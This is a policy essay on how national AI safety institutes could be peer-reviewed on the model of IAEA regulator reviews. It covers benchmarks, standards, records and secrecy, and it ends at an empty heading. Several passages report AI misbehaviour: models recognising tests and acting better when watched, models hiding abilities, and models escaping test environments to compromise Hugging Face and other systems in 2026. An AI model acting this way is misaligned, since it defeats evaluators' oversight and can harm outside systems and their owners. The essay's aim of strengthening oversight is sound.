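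Governments also depend on companies to build tests. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous ends. It is the first test from a research agreement between Scale and CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question could have a dangerous use.

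The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, and Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train their models on it. A centre with $10 million a year could hardly produce many such tests alone. But Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. That gives a reviewer reason to ask whether CAISSI checked the questions and scoring independently, though it does not mean that DualChem favours Meta.

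### Access that companies can withdraw

Voluntary access may threaten an institute's independence more than ministries or recruitment do. A company that dislikes what an institute publishes can hand over its next model later, allow less time for tests or stop cooperating. It does not have to make the threat, because the institute's managers already know this. The British and American institutes would lose much of their value without early access, so they have a strong reason to keep the companies content.

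Defenders of the arrangement can point to two security flaws that CAISI found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session and act as that user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A formal enforcement case would have taken far longer, and a company's lawyers might have advised its engineers to share as little as possible. The AI Security Institute also says close collaboration has given it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, and IRRS missions rely on similar goodwill.

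But OpenAI had good reason to fix the flaw in this example. Cooperation is less dependable when a test result would delay an important release or help a competitor. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they choose. That is an overstatement, because the British and American institutes also test models, but companies choose whether to take part in those tests as well. The external auditors that American developers have promised to hire will have the same problem if each company can pick its own.

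Legal powers would not have to end the informal cooperation. The EU AI Office can ask a company for access first and use its power to demand it only if the company refuses. It is too early to tell whether companies will be as open with the office as they are with the British institute. If they are, the argument that voluntary access produces better information will be much weaker.

### What the institutes already do together

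The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Neither India nor China was a founding member. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

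The network's main practical work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two institutes might disagree about a model only because one phrased its questions differently or ran a compressed version.

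A second exercise, presented in early 2025, covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The testers checked whether models that refused harmful requests in English also refused them in other languages, and found that the safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. Countries such as Kenya could contribute speakers and cultural knowledge that the richer institutes lacked. In July 2025, members ran a third exercise, this time on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

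The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring and evaluating AI. In late 2024, the British and US institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and NIST's website lists another joint exercise by the two under their later names.

Joint tests reveal some of what a peer review would look for under module 6. An institute that cannot reproduce its partners' results has a reason to examine its own methods, and staff learn how their foreign colleagues work. But the members choose the models and tasks together, often use models with downloadable weights, and have time to prepare. An institute could do well in these tests and still lack the staff to test a new model in the week before its release, or the freedom to publish what it finds.

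## What would AI bodies be measured against?

An IRRS team must cite a numbered passage of the IAEA safety standards for each recommendation it makes. Reviewers of an AI evaluation body would have nothing comparable to cite, because governments have not agreed on what such a body must be able to do, how independent it must be or how it must run its tests.

Written requirements would settle arguments between reviewers and the host in advance, and the host would know what to prepare for. Without them, reviewers might all disapprove of an institute that let its staff test models made by companies in which they owned shares, but the institute could reply that national law allowed it and that the reviewers were only describing the habits of their own countries. Another team might not raise the matter at all.

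### How long the nuclear standards took

The IAEA's governors approved a programme of standards for nuclear power plants in September 1974. *IAEA program for the preparation of safety codes and guides* describes a plan to write five codes of practice and about 50 safety guides between 1975 and 1980. One code would cover how governments organise regulation. The IAEA (1974) hoped to finish the most urgent documents in about two years.

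Each document took about two years. The IAEA collected information on national practice, and a group of experts wrote a draft. A technical committee reviewed it, translators put it into several languages, governments commented, and the committees met again to revise it. The IAEA's *An Overview of the Nuclear Safety Standards (NUSS) Programme* shows that the five codes were ready by 1979, when the agency expected to complete the guides in 1982. The IAEA completed the first full set, with 55 guides, in 1985, five years later than planned.

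Countries built nuclear power plants before the standards were ready, and more than 200 power reactors were running by 1979. In the early years the IAEA mostly advised countries case by case, which it found slower and less consistent than working from written criteria.

The IAEA also started its reviews before it had finished its standards. It began sending OSART teams to nuclear power plants in 1982, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, three years before the first set of standards was complete. It began reviewing regulators in 1989 and published guidelines for those reviews in 1993. GS-R-1, the set of requirements that the 2007 team used in Japan, dates from 2000, and the first edition of GSR Part 1 dates from 2010.

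But the reviewers in 1989 could work from a code on governmental organisation that was already ten years old. The nuclear precedent therefore supports starting AI reviews before the standards are mature, though it gives less support to starting with no agreed text at all.

Under IAEA guidelines (2002), early teams compared a country's practices with international standards "insofar as this is possible" and relied on their combined expertise. Unlike today's teams, they made a recommendation when an issue was directly relevant to safety and a suggestion when a change would improve safety only indirectly. Reviewers of AI bodies could use the same distinction because it does not depend on a "shall" sentence in a standard.

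Writing detailed standards too early is also risky because they can become outdated. In 1961 the IAEA published safety procedures for disposing of radioactive waste in the sea, the method that countries developing nuclear power favoured at the time. By the late 1970s, those countries had come to accept underground disposal for most solid waste. A detailed AI testing standard could become outdated much faster.

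*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists AI's fast and uncertain development among the usual objections to comparing the two fields. Eleven years would certainly be too long to wait, but the AI institutes have worked much faster on at least one subject. Members of their international network discussed automated tests in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus in February, and the network published its full guide in July. Having only ten members and choosing a narrow subject helped the network move quickly.

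Requirements for the bodies should also last longer than instructions for testing. A rule against testing a company's models while owning its shares will make sense whatever the models can do. GSR Part 1 was 40 pages in its first edition, and reviewers still use the 2016 revision. The first AI reviews could also help governments write such requirements. According to the IAEA's *IRRS History*, the agency collects mission findings partly to improve its standards.

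### Standards for laboratories and inspectors

The most useful existing text is probably ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It covers impartiality, staff competence, choice of methods, records and the reporting of results. Laboratories that test cybersecurity products already use it, so an institute would have little reason to object that the standard doesn't suit software testing.

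*Preparing for ISO 17025 assessment*, advice from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, describes the kind of fault assessors find. One laboratory used outdated documents and reported the wrong specification limits to a customer. Another gave critical tests to a temporary technician with few checks. An AI institute could easily make similar mistakes, such as scoring a model with an old answer key.

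ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, which is hard for AI testers. A laboratory that measures pesticides can check its method on a sample with a known concentration, but nobody has a model with a known level of danger. The nearest substitute would be a model that researchers have trained to hide an ability, which the testers would then try to find. This would be useful, but it would show only whether they can find that ability in that model, which is much less than a chemist learns from a reference sample.

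Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, a page from the French accreditation body, lists ISO/IEC 17020 as the corresponding standard for inspection bodies. Inspectors rely more on professional judgement than laboratory staff do, so this standard would suit experts who examine a developer's safety documents or try to get around a model's safeguards. It covers the inspectors' independence and consistency, but does not give them a right of entry or specify what a government must let them do.

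ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is much less useful for this purpose. It sets requirements for the management systems of organisations that develop, supply or use AI. An institute that uses one model to grade another's answers could apply it to its own use of AI. But a certificate would show only that the institute manages its AI tools in an orderly way, not that it can test a developer's model or withstand pressure from the developer.

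### The EU code and the institutes' own guidance

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires their model evaluations to be internally valid (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), externally valid (the result holds outside the test) and reproducible (someone else can obtain the same result).

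These are good conditions for any tester, but the code is addressed to developers. Reviewers of the EU AI Office could ask how it checks that companies meet them, but could not use the code to judge whether the office has enough staff or resists lobbying. The code would also be a poor standard for reviewing the American centre, which is supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

Public institutes have written guidance for evaluators too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 and warned that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The most relevant text for a peer review is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, because bodies from ten governments produced it together and most of them are likely to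 host reviews.

The network's guide takes evaluators through choosing a test, running it, keeping records and finding errors. Its scope is narrow. It covers tests that a program or another model can score automatically, and mainly tests of what a model is able to do. It leaves out:

- tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools;
- attempts to break through a model's safeguards;
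- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps people with a task;
- the interpretation of results.

The network may cover these subjects later. For now, its guidance is most detailed for the tests that matter least in judging whether a model is dangerous. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what an agent can do in a computer network and what a given test result means.

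Financial regulators have a better model for the relationship between an AI body and its government, which none of these texts deals with properly. The European Supervisory Authorities (2023), the EU bodies responsible for banking, insurance and securities markets, have published criteria for the independence of financial supervisors that cover undue influence, legal powers, resources and legal action against staff, with a separate principle on personal independence. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, has reviewed its members against five principles that concern the regulator itself. Independence can therefore be reviewed against written criteria outside the nuclear field, although a review team can easily accept independence that exists only on paper, as Japan's experience in 2007 shows.

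| Yardstick | Written for | What it would help to review | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Impartiality, staff, methods, records | Which dangers to test for; the government's duties |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Independence and consistency of expert judgement | Legal powers; methods for testing models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI | The body's own use of AI tools | Competence to test other people's models |
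| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose AI | What a regulator expects of developers' tests | The regulator's own work |
| Network guide | Technical evaluators | Automated tests and their records | Agents, safeguards, interpretation, independence |
| Financial independence criteria | Financial supervisors | Mandate, resources, appointments | Anything specific to AI |

A usable first set of requirements could take its passages on independence from the financial criteria and GSR Part 1, those on laboratory practice from ISO/IEC 17025, and those on test records from the network's guide. Governments would still have to agree to it, and they would probably find the passages on independence hardest to agree to, since so many of their AI bodies sit inside ministries that promote the industry.

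### What reviewers could check now

Reviewers can assess much of an AI body's work without first settling how to prove that a model is safe. They can read its mandate, find out who may change it, and check whether anyone has ever applied its conflict-of-interest rules. To assess staffing, they can borrow from nuclear regulation. The IAEA's *Managing of Competence of the Regulatory Body* defines competence as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that a person needs for a particular task. An AI body could list these for each kind of test and check whether its staff have them.

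Record-keeping is easy to check too. The network advises evaluators to keep the model's full inputs and outputs, and to record its exact version and provider, the settings, and the version of the test code. If another model graded the answers, they should also keep its logs and compare a sample of its grades with human judgement. A reviewer could choose one published result and ask for all of these records.

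Reviewers would then run the test again. The new score will rarely match the original exactly, because models can give different answers to the same question even at settings meant to prevent this. The provider may also have changed how it runs the model, for example by compressing it to save money. Reviewers would therefore have to check whether the new score falls within the institute's reported margin of error, and whether that margin was right.

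The margin can be surprisingly wide. Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model to get its best performance, and the network warns them not to do this with the questions they use for the final score. It suggests setting aside 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for that. With 200 questions, an institute might keep 50 back. If the model answers 30 of those correctly, its score is 60 per cent. As an estimate of how it would do on similar questions, this has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way:

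1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

If the institute only wants to know how the model does on those 50 questions, the uncertainty comes from variation between runs and may be much smaller. Confusing the two is one of three common faults that Future Ethics lists in its summary of a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). The other two are relying on unstated assumptions and calculating the margin with a method that does not fit the score. A reviewer with some statistical training could check for all three.

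Reviewers could also look for signs of pressure on the results. The network recommends that testers write down their plan and have it approved before they receive the model. Comparing that plan with the published report would show whether the institute dropped a test or changed a threshold after seeing the scores. The institute may have a good reason for such a change, but it should record that reason in the file.

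### What a test cannot yet show

Reviewers would have much less basis for deciding whether an institute was right to call a model safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes evaluation as an immature science. Nobody knows how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The paper quotes Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

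Even the terms used for evaluating AI are unsettled. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sought public comment on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still not be dangerous, because answering biology questions is a long way from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that settle for policymakers whether a model is dangerous, such as a trial in which non-experts attempt the task with and without the model.

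The reassuring half of this argument holds only if the testers got the model's best performance. A model may refuse a question, misunderstand the format or do badly because the instructions were poor. It may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. That model is now old, and its successors are probably better at this. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found evidence that believing they are being tested leads models to take fewer covert actions.

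Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. The network asks evaluators to report this, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without writing it down, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still a research problem. A clean result on a behavioural test could therefore mean that the model behaves well in general, or only when it suspects a test. Reviewers can check whether the institute looked for signs of awareness and disclosed them, but they cannot tell from the file which explanation is true.

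Tests also lose value when a model has seen the questions during training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme using data that models have not seen, initially for models that handle both images and text. This makes memorised answers less of a problem, but it does not prevent a model from recognising an unfamiliar test as a test.

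Experts also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous before they intervene. Others, including Miotti and Wasil, want developers to show that it is safe. An inconclusive test would let a model through under the first rule but not under the second. The choice of rule belongs to the host country's legislature, but reviewers could reasonably ask whether the institute's tests fit that choice.

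A serious objection to reviewing AI bodies now is that an institute could keep perfect records of tests that measure nothing important, receive a good report, and then cite it as proof that its verdicts are sound. The best protection is to review the institute's claims as well as its procedures. If a model fails 50 questions about chemistry, the institute should not announce that the model cannot help with chemical weapons. Even without a finished science of evaluation, a reviewer can see that this conclusion goes too far.

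### The danger of the tests themselves

Nuclear regulators mostly oversee hazardous operations run by other people, but an AI institute runs the hazardous system itself, sometimes with reduced safeguards, and deliberately asks it to do dangerous things.

Several tests of AI models went wrong in the summer of 2026. In the best-known case, which PYMNTS mentions, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other developers reported that models under test had entered real companies' systems, in some cases because the test environment had a live internet connection it should not have had. Companies ran most of these tests, but public institutes run the same kind, often on the same models and with less money.

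Any review should therefore cover whether tests are conducted safely. The network's guide advises evaluators to isolate the test environment carefully and turn off internet access unless the test needs it. But this advice is mainly meant to stop models from cheating, for instance by looking up the answers, and the guide refers readers elsewhere for details on agents. An evaluator could follow the advice to keep scores valid without considering the risks to people outside the test environment.

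Reviewers could ask who confirms that a test environment is closed, and whether that person is independent of the team running the test. They could ask who watches a test that runs overnight, who may stop it, and who would warn the owner of an outside system. They would learn more from a harmless drill than from a written procedure. The institute could start a test in which an ordinary program tries to reach a website the institute controls, and the reviewers could time how long the staff take to notice and shut it down.

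Sealing off a test environment makes it less realistic. PYMNTS reports that the Hugging Face incident strengthened calls for tests that more closely resemble real conditions. Realistic tests are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. But the more a test resembles a real network, the more damage a model may do if the network turns out to be real. Each institute will have to decide how to balance realism against isolation, and reviewers should expect to see a record of who made that decision and why.

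### Five modules as questions

The table lists questions for a testing institute, adapted from five IRRS modules. Each is about something that has happened or that staff can demonstrate, because a policy document alone would be too easy to produce.

| IRRS module | Question for an AI body | What reviewers could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Government's responsibilities | Can a minister stop the body from testing a model or publishing a result? | The founding law or decision, and the history of one unwelcome result |
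| 3. The regulator's responsibilities | Could its present staff test a major new model next week, and would any of them profit from the result? | Vacancies, skills needed for each test, declarations of interest |
| 4. Management system | Do staff still follow procedures when a developer gives them only a few days? | The complete file of the year's most hurried test |
| 6. Review and assessment | Can another team repeat the test, and does the conclusion stay within the evidence? | Logs, test code, the original plan and drafts of the report |
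| 10. Emergency preparedness | If a model reached an outside system tonight, who would notice, stop it and warn the owner? | Alarm records and a live drill |

If a regulator has legal powers, reviewers would also ask about inspection and enforcement. At the EU AI Office, for example, they could trace one request for documents from the first letter to the company's answer, and ask what the office did if the answer was incomplete.

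### An invented finding

The following recommendation, the country of Norland and its Model Testing Institute are all invented. The recommendation follows the form of an IRRS finding. Norland had agreed before the visit to let reviewers use ISO/IEC 17025 and the network's guide.

> Observation: In March the institute reported that a new model did not significantly help attackers break into computer networks. The institute kept the scores but not the model's answers, and it cannot say which version of the model the developer supplied. The reviewers could not repeat the test.<br>
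> Basis (1): ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.5.1, under which a laboratory's technical records shall make it possible to repeat its work under conditions as close as possible to the original.<br>
> Basis (2): The network's guide, section C.3, under which evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, provider and settings.<br>
> Recommendation: For every result it publishes, the institute should keep the records another team would need to repeat the test.

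The reviewers address the institute because it can fix the problem without a new law. They do not say the model is dangerous or the March result was wrong, because they cannot know either. A follow-up team could decide whether to close the issue by picking a more recent result and repeating the test.

Now suppose the same team found that nobody at the institute had checked whether its test environment was cut off from the internet. This is much more serious than poor records, but the reviewers would have less to cite. ISO/IEC 17025 requires suitable facilities mainly to keep results valid, and the network's advice on isolation is worded as a "should". Under the IRRS definitions, the team could probably make only a suggestion, which is the mildest form of advice.

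The IAEA's older definition, which based recommendations on how directly a fault affected safety, would avoid this. The first AI reviews could use it while governments write their own requirements. A good first requirement would be that a second person must confirm that the environment is closed before anyone starts testing a dangerous ability. This rule is short and does not depend on any theory of what makes a model safe, and few governments would find it easy to oppose after the summer of 2026.

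## Who could review AI bodies, and what would they be allowed to see?

We found no published proposal for AI institutes or regulators to review one another as nuclear regulators do, though one may exist. Writers on AI have mostly borrowed from the IAEA's safeguards inspections instead. *AI relevant regulation IAEA*, a forum post about what AI regulation could learn from the agency's programmes, lists six reviews available on request, from emergency preparedness to the long-term operation of power plants, but omits the IRRS.

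A few proposals come close. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University working paper, recommends stronger public forums where AI regulators, as well as developers, would have to account for their work. But a public forum doesn't let reviewers read a regulator's files or watch its staff run a test. Other proposals call for an international organisation to do the checking.

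### Certifying countries or inspecting companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues make the proposal closest to an IRRS mission. They want states to create an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would examine whether a country had put agreed minimum standards into law and whether its authorities could enforce them. Other members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips.

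Members might have to write these trade restrictions into their own laws before they could be certified. Punishment for a country that broke the rules would then be automatic, and governments would need to make a political effort only to avoid it. An acknowledged weakness is that the departure of one large market could weaken or even end the arrangement.

The organisation would look at much the same things as an IRRS team, but a country with a poor result would lose trade, as in aviation or finance, so its officials would have more reason to hide problems. The example standards are also demanding. They include licences for developing any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Britain, the United States and the EU would all fail today, because none of them licenses the development of AI models.

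*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes a similar organisation that would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor whether they did.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers an agency that could monitor companies and data centres directly. It would grow out of the institutes' network in five phases. The institutes would first test new models, then build secure ways to share data and methods. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would begin to check compliance and later try out inspections of data centres. Peer reviews would fit well after the second phase, when institutes had begun to rely on each other's methods and needed to know whether their partners followed them.

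The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would give the institutes much more power. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused. An incompetent institute could halt a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue, so somebody would need to check the institutes.

| Proposal | Who is examined | Who examines | After a poor result |
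|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review on the IRRS model | National AI bodies | Staff of foreign AI bodies and other regulators | Advice and a follow-up |
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | A country's rules and their enforcement | An international organisation | Loss of trade |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Companies, data centres and national rules | International inspectors | Loss of access to advanced chips |
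| AI safety treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Models and their developers | National AI institutes | A pause in development |

Scholefield and colleagues also give a practical reason for peer review. They cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, because the tests require security clearance and deep access. Other countries would have to accept the results without repeating the tests, so the next best check would be to review how carefully the institute works.

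### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found several recurring objections to an "IAEA for AI". Software is harder to monitor than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. There is less agreement about AI's dangers than there was about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. Lawfare illustrates the enforcement problem with cases from Iran, Syria and Russia, some of which involve the organisation that monitors chemical weapons rather than the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that industry could capture an AI agency, and that diplomacy moves more slowly than AI development.

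Belfield answers three of these objections. He argues that the leading states already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests will produce better evidence of how serious the threat is. He accepts that a finished model is intangible but points out that training one takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. He considers the IAEA a success because it built agreement on safeguards and gradually extended them from small reactors to a worldwide system.

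His second answer is only partly convincing. As he says, it depends on the most capable models continuing to need vast computing power. It also applies only to training. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and no inspector can count the copies. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this.

Most of these objections matter much less for a review of public bodies. Reviewers would read an institute's files and interview its staff. Neither task is harder because the institute tests software. Reviewers would have no sanctions to enforce. Governments could disagree about the chance of a catastrophe and still agree that someone who tests a company's models should not own shares in that company. But two objections remain serious. Companies control much of the information reviewers would want, and AI may change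 faster than reviewers can report.

Hatz argues that a historical comparison can show what to avoid, even where the two technologies differ. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could reasonably see AI reviews the same way if American and British officials designed them and then invited China to be reviewed.

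### Four possible organisers

The institutes' network is the most practical organiser for a first round of reviews. Its members test models together and have met in Seoul to work on shared methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. They have less experience judging whether a public body is independent or well run. The network's founding members included the United States but not China.

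The network would need to change how it is run. Britain coordinates it and has one of the largest institutes, so Britain would be organising the review of its own institute. A small permanent secretariat would be better. Trager and colleagues report that a secretariat independent of the members seems to make international organisations more credible and effective. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests several tiers of membership, with countries that have an institute at the core. An outer tier could let other countries send observers before deciding whether to host a review.

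The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has organised peer reviews of its members' policies for decades, for example on foreign aid, so it knows how to recruit teams and negotiate a critical report. But it does not test advanced models and would have to borrow experts who do. Its members include the United States but not China.

The United Nations includes both countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is meant to summarise evidence for governments, so reviewing national authorities would be a new task. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international control of AI. The United States would therefore probably not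 let the UN review its AI bodies under this administration.

UN members might also interfere with the findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended letting an advisory council change the wording of the panel's annual report, with a two-thirds vote on each amendment. This might help a general report win political support, but in a review of one country it would let that country's allies vote to remove an embarrassing finding.

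A regional group could more easily recruit reviewers who know the host's language and legal system. The EU could do this soon, but few other regions have enough experienced testers. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes to support countries that lack the expertise or money to run their own tests. These institutes could also organise reviews, but outsiders would have to review any country that relied on an institute's testing.

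| Organiser | Membership | Expertise | Trust between the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Ten founding members | Strong on testing, little experience of reviewing institutions | China is outside |
| OECD | Mostly rich countries | Strong on peer review, no testing of advanced models | China is outside |
| UN body | Nearly every country | Would have to borrow reviewers | Both are members, but Washington objects |
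| Regional group | Neighbouring countries | Good in Europe, thinner elsewhere | Unlikely to include both |

Broad membership may also reduce access. *Who watches the watchers*, a forum post that classifies past arms control agreements, found that agreements between two parties gave more power to inspect, while wider ones gave more room for consultation. The pattern may partly reflect what each agreement was for, but it still supports starting with a few countries that trust each other and letting others observe. Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended a similar division for scientific reports on AI. The UN and a separate expert group would share advisers and observers but work separately, because ties that were too close could slow the experts down.

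*Safer together*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, warns that political changes could end cooperation between institutes, which would be damaging if each depended on the others for a particular kind of test. A secretariat that kept its own methods and records could at least continue working if one large member left.

None of these organisers solves the problem of getting China to take part. But China has twice invited IRRS teams, the most recent with a British leader, so it does not refuse foreign reviewers on principle. It is also a full member of the IAEA and had a say in the agency's standards. An invitation to help write the requirements for AI bodies would probably do more to bring China in than an invitation to be reviewed against finished ones.

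### Who is qualified to review?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing the safety of the most advanced AI. Most work for a handful of non-profit organisations and government institutes. The British institute alone has more than 100 technical staff. If the world total is 300, about a third of the possible reviewers work there and could not take part in a review of Britain.

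The number of days needed is small, however. If three of these specialists joined each review and each spent 22 working days on it, four reviews a year would take 264 days, a little more than one person's working year. Timing is the harder problem, because an institute will not want to release its best tester in the week that a major model arrives. Reviewers could have named substitutes, but only at institutes where more than one person can do the job.

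The rest of the team could come from other fields. A nuclear or financial regulator can judge whether a ministry interferes with an institute, and a laboratory assessor can trace a test result through the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes ordinary computer security auditing as mature and widely used, so security specialists should be easier to find. But these reviewers could approve a badly designed test because its records were in order, so every team would still need several experienced model testers.

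Many of those testers have worked for AI companies or may want to. A ban on anyone who had worked for a developer in the past five years would exclude much of the expertise. It would be better to publish reviewers' past employers and shareholdings, and to bar reviewers from seeing files on a former employer's models. These measures would not stop reviewers from favouring a developer they hope to work for. Reviewers could promise to wait a year before joining any developer whose files they had read, but some good candidates would refuse.

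AI could do some of the reading in a review. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, suggests that AI auditors will become more capable as AI does, though he says nobody knows how far this will go. A model could search thousands of test logs for missing records or changed settings, and human reviewers could check what it flagged. A developer's own model should not be the only one to read files about that developer. The host would also have to run the model on its own computers to keep confidential logs on site.

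### Reviewing a test without seeing the questions

Some tests are secret for good reason. Questions that test whether a model can help make a weapon might also help someone make one. Developers who obtained the questions could train their models to pass. A foreign team would also not be allowed to see the contents of the classified American hacking tests.

Reviewers could still examine how the host carried out such a test. One possible procedure has five steps:

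1. The host gives the reviewers a numbered list of its secret tests from the past year, without describing them.
2. The reviewers choose two.
3. The host shows them the plan, approvals, dates, number of questions and any later changes, with the questions and answers blacked out.
4. The reviewers interview the testers separately and compare their accounts with the file.
5. An official with security clearance from outside the testing agency, for example from the national audit office, reads the full file and answers the reviewers' written questions with yes or no.

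The host could also record a digital fingerprint of each test file before testing a model. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The official could recalculate the code during the review to check whether anyone had altered the questions after seeing the results.

This procedure could reveal that someone had moved a threshold or that an approval never happened, but not whether the questions were any good. The official would also work for the same government as the testers, and might know little about AI. As a partial remedy, reviewers could watch the testers run a harmless test of similar design on a public model. The testers would be on their best behaviour, but reviewers could still judge their skill.

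Company secrets need different rules. Trager and colleagues worry that staff of an international organisation could learn a developer's algorithms or training methods, or that someone could steal the data the organisation stored, so they would leave supervising companies to national regulators. A peer review has the same advantage because it examines the public body rather than the companies.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. A review could settle most of these decisions in advance:

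| Material | What reviewers could see |
|---|---|
| Mandate, budget, vacancies, conflict-of-interest declarations | Everything, with private details removed |
| Plans and logs for tests of publicly available models | Everything, except dangerous answers |
| Files on unreleased models | Copies in the host's offices, with the company's technical details blacked out |
| Secret questions and classified results | Only the procedure |
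| Model weights and training methods | Nothing |

An institute that relies on voluntary access may have promised a company not to show its files to anyone. New access agreements could let reviewers read the procedural records. If a company refused, the report should say that the team could not examine the institute's work on that company's models. Naming the company would put some pressure on it, but the institute might object for fear of losing access.

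The IAEA dealt with a comparable problem when, after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq, it began to use information from national intelligence services, which feared exposing their sources. Trager and colleagues describe how the agency had staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few people see the material, punished leaks and improved its security. Governments could also brief the director general in private. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to help with AI, but think the leading states will still sometimes refuse to share information.

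Governments may suspect one another of spying even when reviewers follow every rule. Trager and colleagues write that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. Hatz cites a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The host could reject individual reviewers, as it can in an IRRS mission. It could also reject all likely critics, so the review report should state how many people it rejected.

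A full review is unrealistic for the United States and China at present. They could begin with emergency arrangements, comparing how each government would warn the other if a model escaped into outside networks. Neither would have to reveal test questions or a model's abilities. They would learn little about the quality of each other's tests, but they would find out whether a warning would get a response.

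Secrecy also raises the risk that reviewers will see only what the host wants them to. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses in safeguards. The agency compares a state's declarations with what inspectors collect and with other sources, including a database of news reports, scientific articles and company announcements. Krawec thinks researchers could build a similar public database for AI fairly soon, because they would need nobody's permission. A review team could use it to prepare questions before reading the host's self-assessment.

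### Can reviewers keep up with AI?

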